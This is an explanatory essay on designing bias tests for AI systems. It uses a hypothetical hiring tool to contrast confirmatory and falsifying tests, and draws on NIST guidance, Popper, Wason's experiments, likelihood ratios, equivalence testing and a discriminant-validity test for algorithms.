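# Testing AI systems for bias: confirmation, falsification and adversarial methods

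## Why the design of a bias test matters

Bias testing checks whether an AI system treats or serves some groups of people, or some viewpoints, worse than others in a way that violates a law, a policy or another stated standard. Developers test before they sell a product. Regulators, researchers and campaigners test afterwards, often because they already suspect a problem. Many testers start out expecting a particular answer, and that expectation can affect which cases they try, what they measure and when they stop.

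A hypothetical hiring tool reads job applications and passes some of them on to a recruiter. The vendor expects the tool to be fair to women. It tests the tool on 200 applications from men and 200 from women, all with unbroken employment, because it expects the tool to handle such records well. The tool passes 120 of each, and the vendor announces that it is fair. A campaign group expects the opposite. It has heard complaints from women who returned to work after a two-year break, so it submits 100 applications like theirs and 100 from men who never took a break. The tool passes 60 of the men and 30 of the women, and the group announces that it discriminates.

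The vendor's and the campaign group's counts can both be accurate. Suppose the tool never uses an applicant's sex but halves the pass rate, from 60% to 30%, for anyone with a career break. The vendor's test missed this penalty because no one in its sample had taken a break. The campaign group varied sex and career breaks together, so it could not tell which of them mattered. The overall pass rates for women and men depend on what share of each has taken a break, which neither side counted. If half the women and a tenth of the men have, the tool passes 45% of women and 57% of men. If only a third of the women have, it passes 50% of them.

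Both sides ran a confirmatory test, in which the tester chooses the cases, measures or stopping point expecting them to support a given answer, whether "biased" or "fair". In a disconfirmatory test, the tester looks for evidence against the favoured answer. The vendor could have run one by submitting applications with career breaks from both sexes, and the campaign group could have done so by adding men with career breaks to its pile. Any test can produce a false positive, which is a report of bias where there is none, or a false negative, which is a failure to report bias that exists. Vendors have more to lose from false positives and campaigners from false negatives, which may partly explain why they pick the cases they do.

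### Two meanings of "bias"

In that story, "bias" could describe the tool or the people testing it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, dealt with both in its voluntary guidance, Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022). The publication starts from the statistical meaning of bias, a systematic distortion as opposed to a random error that averages out. A bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning is biased in this sense, while one whose readings vary randomly around the right weight is imprecise.

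To test an AI system for bias, someone has to say which differences between groups are wrong. US discrimination law provides two standards. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than similar people because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms a group with such a characteristic.

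The imagined tool does not commit disparate treatment, since it never uses sex, but it may well have a disparate impact. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies generally take a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If half the women have taken breaks, the women's selection rate is 79% of the men's, just below the threshold. If a third have, it is 88%, above it. The figure was 100% in the vendor's own sample and 50% in the campaign group's.

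The legal standards are unsettled. Schwartz and colleagues point out that federal appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff must show that a disparity is large enough to matter in practice, or only that chance is an unlikely explanation. Disability claims, by contrast, often allege that an assessment "screened out" one person because of a disability. A tool can do that even if disabled applicants score well as a group, so a comparison of group averages would miss it.

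The tester's bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. The glossary of the NIST publication illustrates it with the psychologist Peter Wason's experiments, in which people trying to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers overwhelmingly tried sets that fitted their own guess. Confirmation bias does not require dishonesty, and the vendor may sincerely think that unbroken careers make a representative sample. The NIST publication also warns that being aware of such biases does not ensure control over them.

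Schwartz and colleagues sort bias in AI into three categories, and the hiring tool could suffer from all of them:

- Systemic bias comes from the rules and habits of institutions, with or without conscious prejudice. An employer that has always promoted people with unbroken careers passes that preference on in its records.
- Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative samples and from faults in processing. A training set with few returners in it may give poor predictions about them.
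- Human bias comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build, use or check the system. A recruiter may trust a low score because it matches a hunch.

NIST's scheme classifies confirmation bias as a human bias, so it covers the tester's errors as well as the system's. NIST illustrated its publication's message with an iceberg, showing technical bias above the waterline and human and systemic bias below.

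That wider view rests on the idea of a socio-technical system, which means an AI model together with the people, institutions and uses around it. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, who coined it in 1951 to describe how industrial workers and their machinery affect one another. In one case from the NIST publication, researchers ran an online advertisement for careers in science and engineering that was meant to reach women and men alike, but over 20% more men than women saw it. Nobody had told the algorithm to prefer men. It minimised cost, and women are a more expensive audience for advertisers because they make more household purchases. A tester who inspected only the code, and not the advertising market around it, would have found nothing about sex.

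The way people use an AI system can also change after it is built. Developers built an algorithm to pre-screen homeless people for housing, but several US cities used it as a full assessment, and the developers began to phase it out. A test of the original product would not have covered that use. An audit is a structured examination of an AI system against a stated standard, by insiders or outsiders, but people in the field also use the word for a company's internal risk tracking or for general documentation. Schwartz and colleagues found that audits varied widely in quality, even as laws were starting to require them for hiring systems.

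### NIST's criticism of AI testing

Engineers group their checks under the term test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) adapts its definitions from international standards. It defines verification as checking a system against its specification, and validation as checking that the system meets the needs of its intended use. If the specification omits career breaks, the imagined vendor's tool could pass verification and still not meet the needs of the employer who buys it.

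Schwartz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that test, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) "does not amount to a full application of the scientific method". In TEVV, teams look for problems after the fact and repair them. A scientist is supposed to state a hypothesis, design an experiment to test it, and only then collect data. They also wrote that many AI teams play down solid experimental design, including the steps that would limit confirmation bias.

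They gave modest evidence for this, citing anecdotes and the frequency of publicly recorded bias incidents. Incident counts show that biased systems reach the public, but not how developers tested them, and even a careful team can miss something. The publication also doesn't survey testing practice. The charge is plausible, and they were well placed to make it, but their claim about "many" projects is based on impressions.

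Their demand on method is easier to assess. They wrote that hypotheses should be testable and that models should be "falsifiable or at least verifiable". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "The tool is fair" is not falsifiable until somebody names a standard, but "among all applicants, women pass at no less than 80% of the men's rate" is. Accepting claims that are only verifiable weakens the demand considerably. The vendor's claim would be acceptable, even though the vendor verified it with 400 applications that could not have shown it to be wrong.

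Alongside this demand, the publication mentions a comparison between AI and "cargo cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's name for work that looks like science without following its method. Feynman took the image from stories of Pacific islanders who built imitation runways after the Second World War in the hope that cargo planes would return. Schwartz and colleagues attribute the comparison to other commentators, who based it on the opacity of the models, the difficulty of reproducing results and the reliance on trial and error. Opacity is the weakest of these grounds where bias is concerned, because a tester can predict how a neural network will treat two groups, and find that the prediction was wrong, without understanding the network's inner workings.

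Trial and error is a more serious problem because it leads to data dredging, which means testing so many hypotheses on a dataset that some appear statistically significant by luck. The usual threshold for significance allows a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. A campaign group that makes 20 independent comparisons on an unbiased tool therefore has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" finding (1 − 0.95²⁰). A NIST report raises the same concern about developers. If they adjust settings enough across many candidate models, one model will seem highly accurate on a standard dataset. The same problem arises when a developer tries version after version until one passes a fairness check, and a report on only that version will look like any other pass.

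They also warned that data-driven tools can worsen confirmation bias, even among experts, when an expected outcome guides the work. They cited a review of hundreds of algorithms for identifying COVID, few of which proved effective. Researchers had hoped the algorithms would succeed, but the review does not isolate confirmation bias as the cause of the failures.

A test can also lack what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures something other than what it is supposed to. No dataset contains "suitability for employment", so developers use measurable proxies, such as time spent in previous jobs or hours lost from work. Some add distance from the workplace, because long commutes may lead people to quit, but this lowers the scores of whole neighbourhoods. The German broadcaster BR24 examined a hiring system that was supposed to assess personality from voice, gestures and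 facial expressions, and found that candidates scored higher when they wore glasses or sat in front of a bookshelf. A comparison of average scores for men and women could have shown no difference and still missed this more basic fault. One recommendation is to reject products of this kind outright instead of trying to make them bias-free.

Schwartz and colleagues recommended that people outside the development team take part in impact assessments, because a team that assesses its own work is more prone to confirmation bias. They also recommended "effective challenge", in which independent experts with the power to force changes critically review the work. They did not claim that these measures would completely solve the problem.

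### What NIST has published since 2022

NIST has followed up the statistical side of the criticism most directly. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that accompanied draft guidance in January 2026, it conceded that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items that a program runs and scores. A later publication deals with faults in how evaluators analyse these scores. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, the faults include implicit assumptions, confusion between different performance measures and poor estimates of uncertainty.

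In summer 2026 the agency also began offering tests on data that developers have not seen. Bordoloi (2026), in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*, reports that the programme starts with image analysis and aims to reduce the risk that test material has leaked into training. Unseen data would make it harder for a vendor to tune its product to the test, but would not help if the dataset left out the career breaks.

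The socio-technical side has moved more slowly, but in one pilot NIST (2025) tested AI applications with a list of pre-set prompts, with red teaming (people deliberately trying to make the system fail) and with field testing, in which people used the applications for ordinary tasks. It scored each application from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. In the example results, a meal planner scored worst under the pre-set prompts (6.30, against 3.39 for red teaming and 2.80 for field testing). A television guide scored worst in field testing, at 4.29, and a trip planner under red teaming, at 2.88. A tester who used only one method would have missed the worst score for two of the three applications. The scores are rough, since the methods used partly different questions and the meal planner was tested with only eight pre-set prompts, but they show how much the choice of method can affect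 the results.

That pilot tested for bias only by proxy. The red-teamers tried to make the meal planner break dietary restrictions, which their instructions described as a stand-in for risks "such as harmful bias". But an application that respects a nut allergy may still serve one group of people worse than another.

Other NIST documents vary in how much attention they give to bias. The agency's general framework for managing AI risk, released in January 2023, lists "fair with their harmful biases managed" among the traits of trustworthy systems; NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page now says that a revision is under way. The 2025 outline for a testing standard asks organisations to ensure that their assessors are independent, and cautions that it may never be possible to test some disputed ethical questions fully. Its list of typical concerns includes security, privacy and performance,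 but not bias. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, gives organisations a four-stage method for building assessments around their own objectives. That flexibility suits a field with so many uses, but it also leaves an organisation free to choose its own test cases, like the imagined vendor. The agency's newest evaluation draft, which it announced on 24 November in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from advanced AI.

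Schwartz, who led the 2022 work, has also looked to other sciences for solutions. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz and colleagues note that psychology and related fields responded to their own crisis of unrepeatable results with measures such as preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before they see the data, and adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together. *Reality Check* credits these measures with "varying levels of improvement".

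### Finding bias and establishing it

People ask two questions about a confirmatory test, and the answers can differ. One is whether it can find bias at all. The campaign group looked where it suspected bias and found that women returning from a break passed at half the rate of the men in its sample. The vendor's sample could never have produced this lead.

The other question is whether such a test can establish that bias is present or absent. The campaign group's figures would have looked the same whether the tool penalised women for being women or penalised career breaks in anyone. These faults need different repairs and fall under different legal doctrines. The vendor's 400 applications would have produced the same equal score whether or not the tool penalised career breaks, and adding another 40,000 of the same kind would not have changed that.

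## What logic and probability say about tests that expect an answer

Philosophers have long argued about evidence like the imagined vendor's. In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (first published in German in 1934), Karl Popper wrote that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A single black swan shows that the conclusion is false.

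### One failure against many passes

A universal statement, meaning a claim about every member of a class, never follows from observations of individual members, but one observation can contradict it. Popper called this an asymmetry between verifying and falsifying. For example, one pair of applications that differ only in sex but receive different scores refutes the claim "this system never scores two applicants differently because of their sex". Even 10,000 pairs with identical scores would not prove the claim, because the next pair could still differ.

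A critic's claim often has the opposite form, such as "this system treats men and women differently in some cases". One clear case proves it, but no finite number of passed tests refutes it, because such a case might exist among the inputs nobody has tested. So a campaigner trying to confirm discrimination may run exactly the same test as a scientist trying to falsify the vendor's claim of fairness.

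Popper denied that passing tests makes a theory true, or even probable. A theory that survives severe tests has "proved its mettle", and scientists keep it until a later result overthrows it. He also held that a statement is more informative the more it rules out. "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" rules out nothing, so no weather can refute it. By that measure, a vendor who promises to meet the four-fifths rule in every age group makes a more informative claim than one who promises to meet it overall, because a bad result in any one age group would refute the claim.

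Few claims about real systems are universal in Popper's sense, though. Many language models generate text partly at random and may answer the same question differently each time, so one mismatched pair shows very little. The four-fifths rule concerns rates, so a single applicant's result can't show a breach. The psychologists Klayman and Ha (1987) point out in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that when there is random error, a falsification is only some evidence against a hypothesis, and a confirmation also provides some evidence for it.

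Statisticians can conclude more from a run of passes than Popper would allow, provided they claim only that failures are rare, not that they never happen. Suppose a tester draws 300 applications at random from those an employer receives, submits each one under a man's name and again under a woman's, and gets the same decision both times in all 300. If the tool really treated the two versions differently in 1% of applications, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At the conventional 95% confidence level, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but not a rate just below that. An employer with 100,000 applicants a year could still be mistreating almost 1,000 of them. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean trials.

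This arithmetic works only for test cases drawn at random from the applications the tool will process. The vendor left out applicants with career breaks, so passes in its sample can't show how low the failure rate is for them, however many there are.

People can always rescue a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption or changing a definition, and Popper also addressed this objection to his own view. The vendor, for example, might respond to the low pass rate among returners by saying that skills go stale, or that it only ever meant "fair" to apply to continuous careers. Popper admitted that logic permits such moves and proposed a rule of method to exclude them. The nearest equivalent in bias testing is for testers to write down the standard and the population before they see any results, which is part of preregistration.

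### When the fault lies in the test

It is sometimes justified to rescue a hypothesis from a failed prediction. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can only condemn a group of hypotheses, never a single one. Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles, combined with his assumptions about how water attracts and repels them, implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the reverse. His result showed that the theory or at least one of the assumptions was wrong, but not which, though many took it to refute the projectile theory. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient without taking the body apart the way a watchmaker takes apart a watch.

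In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all claims to knowledge, and philosophers now speak of the Duhem-Quine thesis (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*).

The campaign group's test had this structure. The group predicted that a fair tool would pass both piles equally often, which assumed that the piles differed only in sex. But only the women had taken breaks. The group also assumed that the tool read every file correctly and that nobody changed its settings between the two piles. A defender of the vendor could blame the result on any of these assumptions.

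What a tester can conclude from a pass also depends on assumptions. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) write the inference as M ∧ A → I, where a measured score M supports a conclusion I only together with assumptions A. Even to predict how a model will do on new cases of the same kind, a tester normally has to assume that the developers did not use the test data to build the model, that the data are independent draws from the population of interest, and that there are enough of them. The vendor's 400 applications do not meet the assumption about the population.

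One of their case studies is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did poorly. Some researchers asked whether life outcomes are unpredictable in principle, but too small a sample, or data that left out important facts, could have produced the same poor scores. Likewise, when every method in an audit fails to find bias, the cause may be a small sample or missing data rather than an absence of bias.

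*The Idea That a Scientific Theory Can Be 'Falsified' Is a Myth*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that falsification "cannot work even in principle". It points out that physicists kept Newton's laws for decades although Mercury's orbit contradicted them. It also warns that opponents of vaccines or climate science seize on stray contrary results and claim to have refuted the consensus, which should be judged by the preponderance of the evidence. The warning applies to bias testing, where either side can exaggerate the importance of one odd output.

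But the general argument goes too far. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied that such theses are either true but harmless or dramatic but false. A tester can always blame an assumption, but doing so may not be reasonable, and the assumptions behind a bias test are usually much easier to check than those behind nineteenth-century optics. The campaign group could submit applications from men with career breaks. It could also run a negative control, a comparison in which no effect should appear, by submitting two interchangeable sets of men's applications. A gap between the two sets would mean that the procedure was at fault.

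Duhem also quotes a warning from the physiologist Claude Bernard that applies to both of the imagined testers. Bernard wrote that people with too much faith in their own theories observe badly, and so do people who experiment only to destroy someone else's theory, because both groups neglect whatever does not suit their purpose.

### Looking where one expects an effect

Bernard's warning came from laboratory experience. Wason (1960) studied the same problem experimentally in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. He told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To discover it, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after every set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

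Many students guessed something like "numbers going up in twos" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. These all fitted, because Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students announced the correct rule first time, thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced a rule. One man, told that "an ascending series with regular steps" was wrong, immediately announced the same rule in longer words. The six who were right first time had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and about a fifth of their sets broke Wason's rule. The students who began with a wrong answer had tried fewer than four on average, and almost none of those broke it.

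Schwartz and colleagues describe this experiment in the glossary of the NIST publication but call it the "Wason selection task", which is the name of a different experiment. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* dates the selection task to the mid-1960s. In that task, people see four cards, for example E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only the E and the 7 can break the rule, but people mostly pick the E and the 4, or the E alone. In four experiments that Wason and Shapiro summarise, students generally did not pick the card that could have falsified the rule.

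The mix-up does not affect NIST's definition of confirmation bias, and auditors can still learn from the card task. To check the claim "if an applicant is qualified, the tool passes them", an auditor needs the files of qualified applicants and the files of rejected ones. Reading the files of applicants the tool passed cannot disprove the claim, just as turning over the 4 cannot disprove the rule in the card task.

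*Sensible reasoning in two tasks* reports that later studies mostly agree with Wason's account of the number task, but adds that trying to disconfirm a guess is not the only rational way to find the rule. To explain why, Klayman and Ha described the students as following a positive test strategy, which means checking the cases that one expects to have the property of interest. The strategy failed here because of the rule Wason had picked. Every set of numbers that fitted the guess "going up in twos" also fitted the true rule, "going up", so no such set could refute the guess. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who tried 1, 3, 5 as an example of going up in twos would have learned at once that the guess was wrong.

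A guess and the truth can overlap in five ways. The table applies them to the imagined hiring tool, which halves the chances of anyone with a career break. A single application can't show that drop, so a "case" here means a batch large enough to show it.

| The tester's guess: the tool penalises… | How the guess relates to the truth | Cases inside the guess that would refute it | Cases outside the guess that would refute it |
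|---|---|---|---|
| women with career breaks | lies inside it | none | men with breaks |
| women | partly overlaps it | women without breaks | men with breaks |
| anyone with a break or many short jobs | surrounds it | people with many short jobs and no break | none |
| people who have never left their first job | does not touch it | all of them | anyone with a break |
| anyone with a career break | matches it | none | none |

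If the campaign group was claiming that the tool penalises women, it could have refuted the claim by testing women with unbroken careers, who pass at the normal rate. It did not need to test men. Its mistake was to test only women with breaks, for whom its guess and the truth predicted the same result. If it was making the narrower claim about women with breaks, it was in the same position as Wason's students, and only applications from men could have corrected it.

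Testers don't know in advance which row they are in. Klayman and Ha showed that they can still estimate which kind of check is more likely to prove them wrong, based on how common the effect is and how many cases their guess covers. Suppose a tool mistreats 500 of 10,000 applicants. A tester suspects that it mistreats a particular 500, and is right about 250 of them. The guess is then wrong for 250 of the 500 suspected applicants (50%) and for 250 of the other 9,500 (2.6%), whom the tool mistreats but the tester didn't suspect. A randomly chosen suspected applicant is therefore 19 times as likely to reveal an error as a randomly chosen unsuspected one. In general, if the guess covers about as many cases as the effect does, and the effect occurs in fewer than half of all cases, testers are more likely to find out that they are wrong by checking cases where they expect the effect.

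That is a valid reason to check suspected cases, but doing so exposes only one type of mistake, the false alarm. It cannot uncover the 250 people whom the tool mistreats and nobody suspected. Klayman and Ha note that the choice of which cases to check should depend on which mistake does more harm. In their examples, a personnel director may worry mainly about hiring incompetent people, while a doctor facing a dangerous infectious disease should check the patients who tested negative. For somebody auditing a hiring tool, missing a bias that nobody suspected is often the more serious mistake.

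The tester can find it with less work than searching 9,500 files by starting from people whom the tool is known to have mistreated and checking whether they fit the guess. In the example half of them do not, so a few cases should be enough to cast doubt on the guess. Complaints are an obvious source of such cases, although they are biased too, since a campaign group mostly hears from people like its members. Some cases cannot be checked at all. Klayman and Ha give the example of a university admissions panel, which can see how the students it accepted turned out but not how the rejected ones would have done. Employers likewise cannot see how the applicants they rejected would have performed.

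Many more people found the rule in the number task when experimenters labelled every set of three "DAX" or "MED" instead of telling them whether it fit. They still tested only what they expected, but now they had two rules to test. A team could do the same by treating "fair to returners" and "unfair to returners" as separate hypotheses and looking for good examples of each.

### How much a result is worth

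Klayman and Ha also discuss interviewers who were trying to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts can both answer that question and are likely to give similar answers, so the interviewer learns little from the reply.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result supports the claim that a system is biased. It is the chance of getting the result if the system is biased divided by the chance if the system is fair. Multiplying the odds of bias before the test by this ratio gives the odds afterwards. Suppose a test flags 90% of biased systems but also 60% of fair ones. The ratio for a flag is 90/60, or 1.5. A tester who starts from even odds should move to odds of 3 to 2, so a flag raises the probability of bias from 50% to only 60%. A pass is more informative. Biased systems pass 10% of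 the time and fair ones 40%, a ratio of one quarter, so a pass lowers the probability of bias from 50% to 20%.

A test that flags 90% of biased systems and only 5% of fair ones does far better. A biased system is now 18 times as likely to be flagged as a fair one, so a flag raises the probability of bias to about 95%. The test catches the same share of biased systems as before, so the whole improvement comes from flagging fewer fair ones. A critic who reports only that a method "detects nine out of ten biased systems" leaves out how often it flags fair systems, which matters most for interpreting a flag.

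Vendors tend to make the opposite mistake. If a gentle test flags 10% of biased systems and 1% of fair ones, a flag raises the probability of bias from 50% to 91%, but a pass lowers it only to 48%. Flags are informative on a gentle test and passes are informative on a harsh one, so each side learns most from the result it did not expect.

Nobody can design a test that they should expect, on average, to strengthen their own view, because the possible changes in belief, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero. When half of systems are biased, the harsh test flags 75% of all systems. The probability that a system is biased rises to 60% if it is flagged and falls to 20% if it passes, and the weighted average of the two is the original 50%.

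This principle exposes a problem with the standard advice to try to falsify a hypothesis. In *Subtle Forms of Confirmation Bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, abramdemski (2017) imagines a scientist who proposes a new theory of a disease and predicts a spike in a certain blood chemical. The theory would be false if no spike appeared, so the test meets Popper's standard. But anyone who knew the scientist's past results would have predicted the spike without the theory. abramdemski thinks it is better to ask which result would distinguish between several plausible explanations.

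The campaign group's test shows why this is good advice. If the tool treated all 200 applications alike, chance would produce a gap as large as 60 passes to 30 in about one in 50,000 such tests, so the result counts heavily against equal treatment. But the hypotheses "the tool penalises women who take breaks" and "the tool penalises anyone who takes a break" both predicted the same gap, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the result gives no reason to prefer either.

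### Severe tests and their critics

The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo has tried to turn Popper's demand for severe tests into a statistical requirement. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false. *Confirming the Null* (Dale, 2024) describes such a test as a good-faith attempt at refutation with a high chance of finding an error if there is one. Mayo wants the requirement to guard against tests that are too sensitive or not sensitive enough.

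By this standard, the same test can be severe for one claim and lax for another. The harsh test above catches 90% of biased systems, so passing it is some evidence that a system is fair. A flag from it is weak evidence of bias, because it also flags 60% of fair systems. The vendor's 400 applications were not a severe test of any claim about career breaks.

Bayesian critics object that severity leaves out how plausible the claim was to start with. Suppose that only one system in 100 is biased, and that we use the good test, which flags 90% of biased systems and 5% of fair ones. Out of 10,000 systems, it will flag 90 of the 100 biased ones and 495 of the 9,900 fair ones. The claim that a flagged system is biased has passed a fairly severe test, but it is still wrong about 85% of the time. Frequentists like Mayo define probability by how often a procedure errs, and they do not assign probabilities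 to hypotheses, because a particular system is either biased or it isn't. That position is consistent, but an agency with 585 flagged systems needs to know how many are false alarms, and it can calculate this with Bayesian methods if somebody can estimate the base rate.

A more basic difficulty in practice is that the tester doesn't start out knowing the 90% or the 5%. "Biased" covers many faults, and a test that reliably catches a penalty on women's names may be useless for detecting a penalty on career breaks. A claim that a test is severe therefore has to specify the fault. The tester can then estimate the detection rate by planting that fault in a copy of the system and measuring how often the test finds it.

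### "No significant difference" and equivalence

Most reports on bias give a p-value rather than a likelihood ratio or a measure of severity. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were really no difference. The usual threshold for significance is 0.05, or 5%. The usual calculation assumes that the tester fixed the sample size beforehand, and tests that may stop early need a different calculation.

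Which results count as "at least as extreme" depends on the direction the tester has in mind. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 550 of 1,000 women. A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction and gives a p-value of about 0.025, which is significant. A campaign group that expects bias against women might instead run a one-sided test, which counts only results at least as bad for women as this one. Because the tool selected more women than men, almost every possible result qualifies, and the p-value is about 0.99. The group could truthfully report no significant evidence of bias against women without mentioning that the same figures are significant evidence of a gap in women's favour.

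One-sided tests also make it easier to find what one expects. If the tool selected 54% of men and 50% of women, again with 1,000 of each, the two-sided p-value would be 0.07 and the one-sided value 0.04. A tester who chooses the one-sided test after seeing which group is behind turns a non-significant result into a significant one. A one-sided test is defensible if the tester chooses it in advance and only one direction of difference would violate the stated standard. Under a law that protects both sexes, there seems to be little reason to count only one direction.

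A finding of "no significant difference", which vendors like to report, may only mean that the test was small, though it is often taken to mean that the system is fair. A vendor can make this result likely by testing very few people. If a tool passes 30 of 50 men and 23 of 50 women, the women's pass rate is 77% of the men's, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.16). If the true pass rates were 60% and 45%, a test of this size would miss the difference about two times in three.

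Dale traces the error to the habit of treating "no difference" as the default. Calling it the null hypothesis, the one investigators keep unless the data justify rejecting it, is not a reason to believe it. Some textbooks compare a statistical test to a criminal trial, in which the defendant goes free unless the evidence of guilt is strong, but an investigator, unlike a court, doesn't have to give a verdict and can say that the evidence is inconclusive.

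Dale's alternative uses the confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data. It confirms a claim if the whole interval lies within the range the claim allows, rejects it if the whole interval lies outside that range, and otherwise leaves it undecided. In the example with 1,000 of each sex, the 95% interval for the women's lead runs from 0.6 to 9.4 percentage points. This excludes zero, so the method rejects exact equality. It could never confirm exact equality, because every interval has some width and so includes differences other than zero.

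The psychologist Frick, whose argument Dale discusses, replied that zero is a special number and that one may have good reason to believe in it beforehand. This is sometimes true of software. An engineer who reads the imagined tool's code can see that it never uses an applicant's sex, so changing only that entry has exactly no effect. Counting outcomes could not have established this.

Equivalence testing avoids this problem by changing the claim. The tester tries to show that the difference is smaller than some tolerance, such as five percentage points in either direction, rather than that there is no difference. Because the new claim covers a range of values, an interval estimate can fit inside it. The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap of five points or more in the men's favour and one to rule out the same gap in the women's favour. The starting assumption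 is now unequal treatment, which the data must rule out, so a vendor with a small sample fails to show fairness instead of being judged fair by default. Dale argues that the method satisfies Mayo's requirements for a severe test, and that the fallacies she warns about come from attempts to confirm an exact value.

With a tolerance of five points, the result for 1,000 men and 1,000 women is undecided, because the interval reaches 9.4. With a tolerance of ten points, it would confirm equivalence, even though the difference is statistically significant. Both can be true because the gap is probably real and probably under ten points. A tester who sets the tolerance after seeing the data can choose the conclusion. Statistics cannot determine the tolerance, which has to come from a law, a policy or an argument about how much harm a gap does.

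What the vendor's results show also depends on the tolerance. In its test, 120 of 200 men and 120 of 200 women passed, and the 95% interval for the difference is plus or minus 9.6 points. That is too wide for a five-point tolerance, which would take about 740 applicants of each sex at the same pass rates. But 400 applications are enough for the four-fifths rule, because the interval for the ratio of women's to men's pass rates runs from 0.85 to 1.17, which is entirely above 0.8. The vendor could have fixed the legal threshold in advance, run a proper equivalence test and passed. The result would hold only for applicants with unbroken careers, because the sample included no one else.

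## Statistical tests that let a claim of fairness fail

An equivalence test on pass rates assumes that a tool's scores measure something relevant to the job, but that assumption can also be wrong. Amazon's recruiting algorithm, for example, marked down applications from women's colleges. A developer who checked such an algorithm against the employer's past hiring decisions might well find it accurate, because those decisions could contain the same prejudice. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a test of whether an algorithm predicts what its makers intended better than it predicts something they ruled out, such as race.

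### A placebo for an algorithm

In a trial of a headache pill, some patients receive an inert pill. If they improve as much as the patients who took the drug, the researchers can't credit the improvement to the drug. Economists studying a new law check whether its supposed effect had already appeared before the law came into force. Both are negative controls, like the two interchangeable sets of men's applications that the campaign group could have submitted.

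Psychologists apply the same logic to questionnaires. A depression questionnaire has discriminant validity with respect to anxiety if it does not simply measure anxiety. The two conditions often occur together, so some correlation is unavoidable, but the scores should correlate more strongly with depression than with anxiety. A doctor who relies on a questionnaire that fails this check may prescribe the wrong treatment. Psychologists usually judge discriminant validity by comparing correlations, with no agreed cut-off. Coston replaces the comparison with a hypothesis test.

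Coston designed the method for cases where nobody can observe the real target. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, wanted an algorithm to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud depends on intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as a proxy, including honest mistakes. The test needs only proxies like this one, provided they reflect the real target better than the forbidden outcome does.

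The procedure has four steps:

1. The tester names one or more permissible outcomes and an impermissible one. For a law school's admissions algorithm, the permissible outcomes might be first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, and the impermissible one might be race.
2. The tester sets aside some of the data and uses it to turn the algorithm's score into a probability, separately for each outcome. This step is called calibration. A score built to predict grades gets its own conversion into a probability of being white.
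3. For everyone in the remaining data, the tester measures how far each probability was from the truth. The usual measure is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the algorithm gave that a 90% chance, the loss is 0.11, and if it gave it a 10% chance, the loss is 2.30.
4. With a single permissible outcome, the tester checks whether losses on the impermissible outcome tend to be larger. With several, the tester ranks the losses for each person from smallest to largest and checks whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than it would if someone had shuffled the ranks at random.

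Like an equivalence test, this test starts from an unfavourable assumption that the data must overturn. Here the assumption is that the algorithm predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as one of the permissible ones. Coston limits the chance that a faulty algorithm passes to 5%, but doesn't limit the chance that a sound one fails. A critic therefore can't treat a failure as proof of bias, because the algorithm may be predicting race or the sample may have been too small to show that it isn't. Coston recommends collecting more data first and, if the algorithm still fails, reconsidering whether anyone should be predicting this outcome at all.

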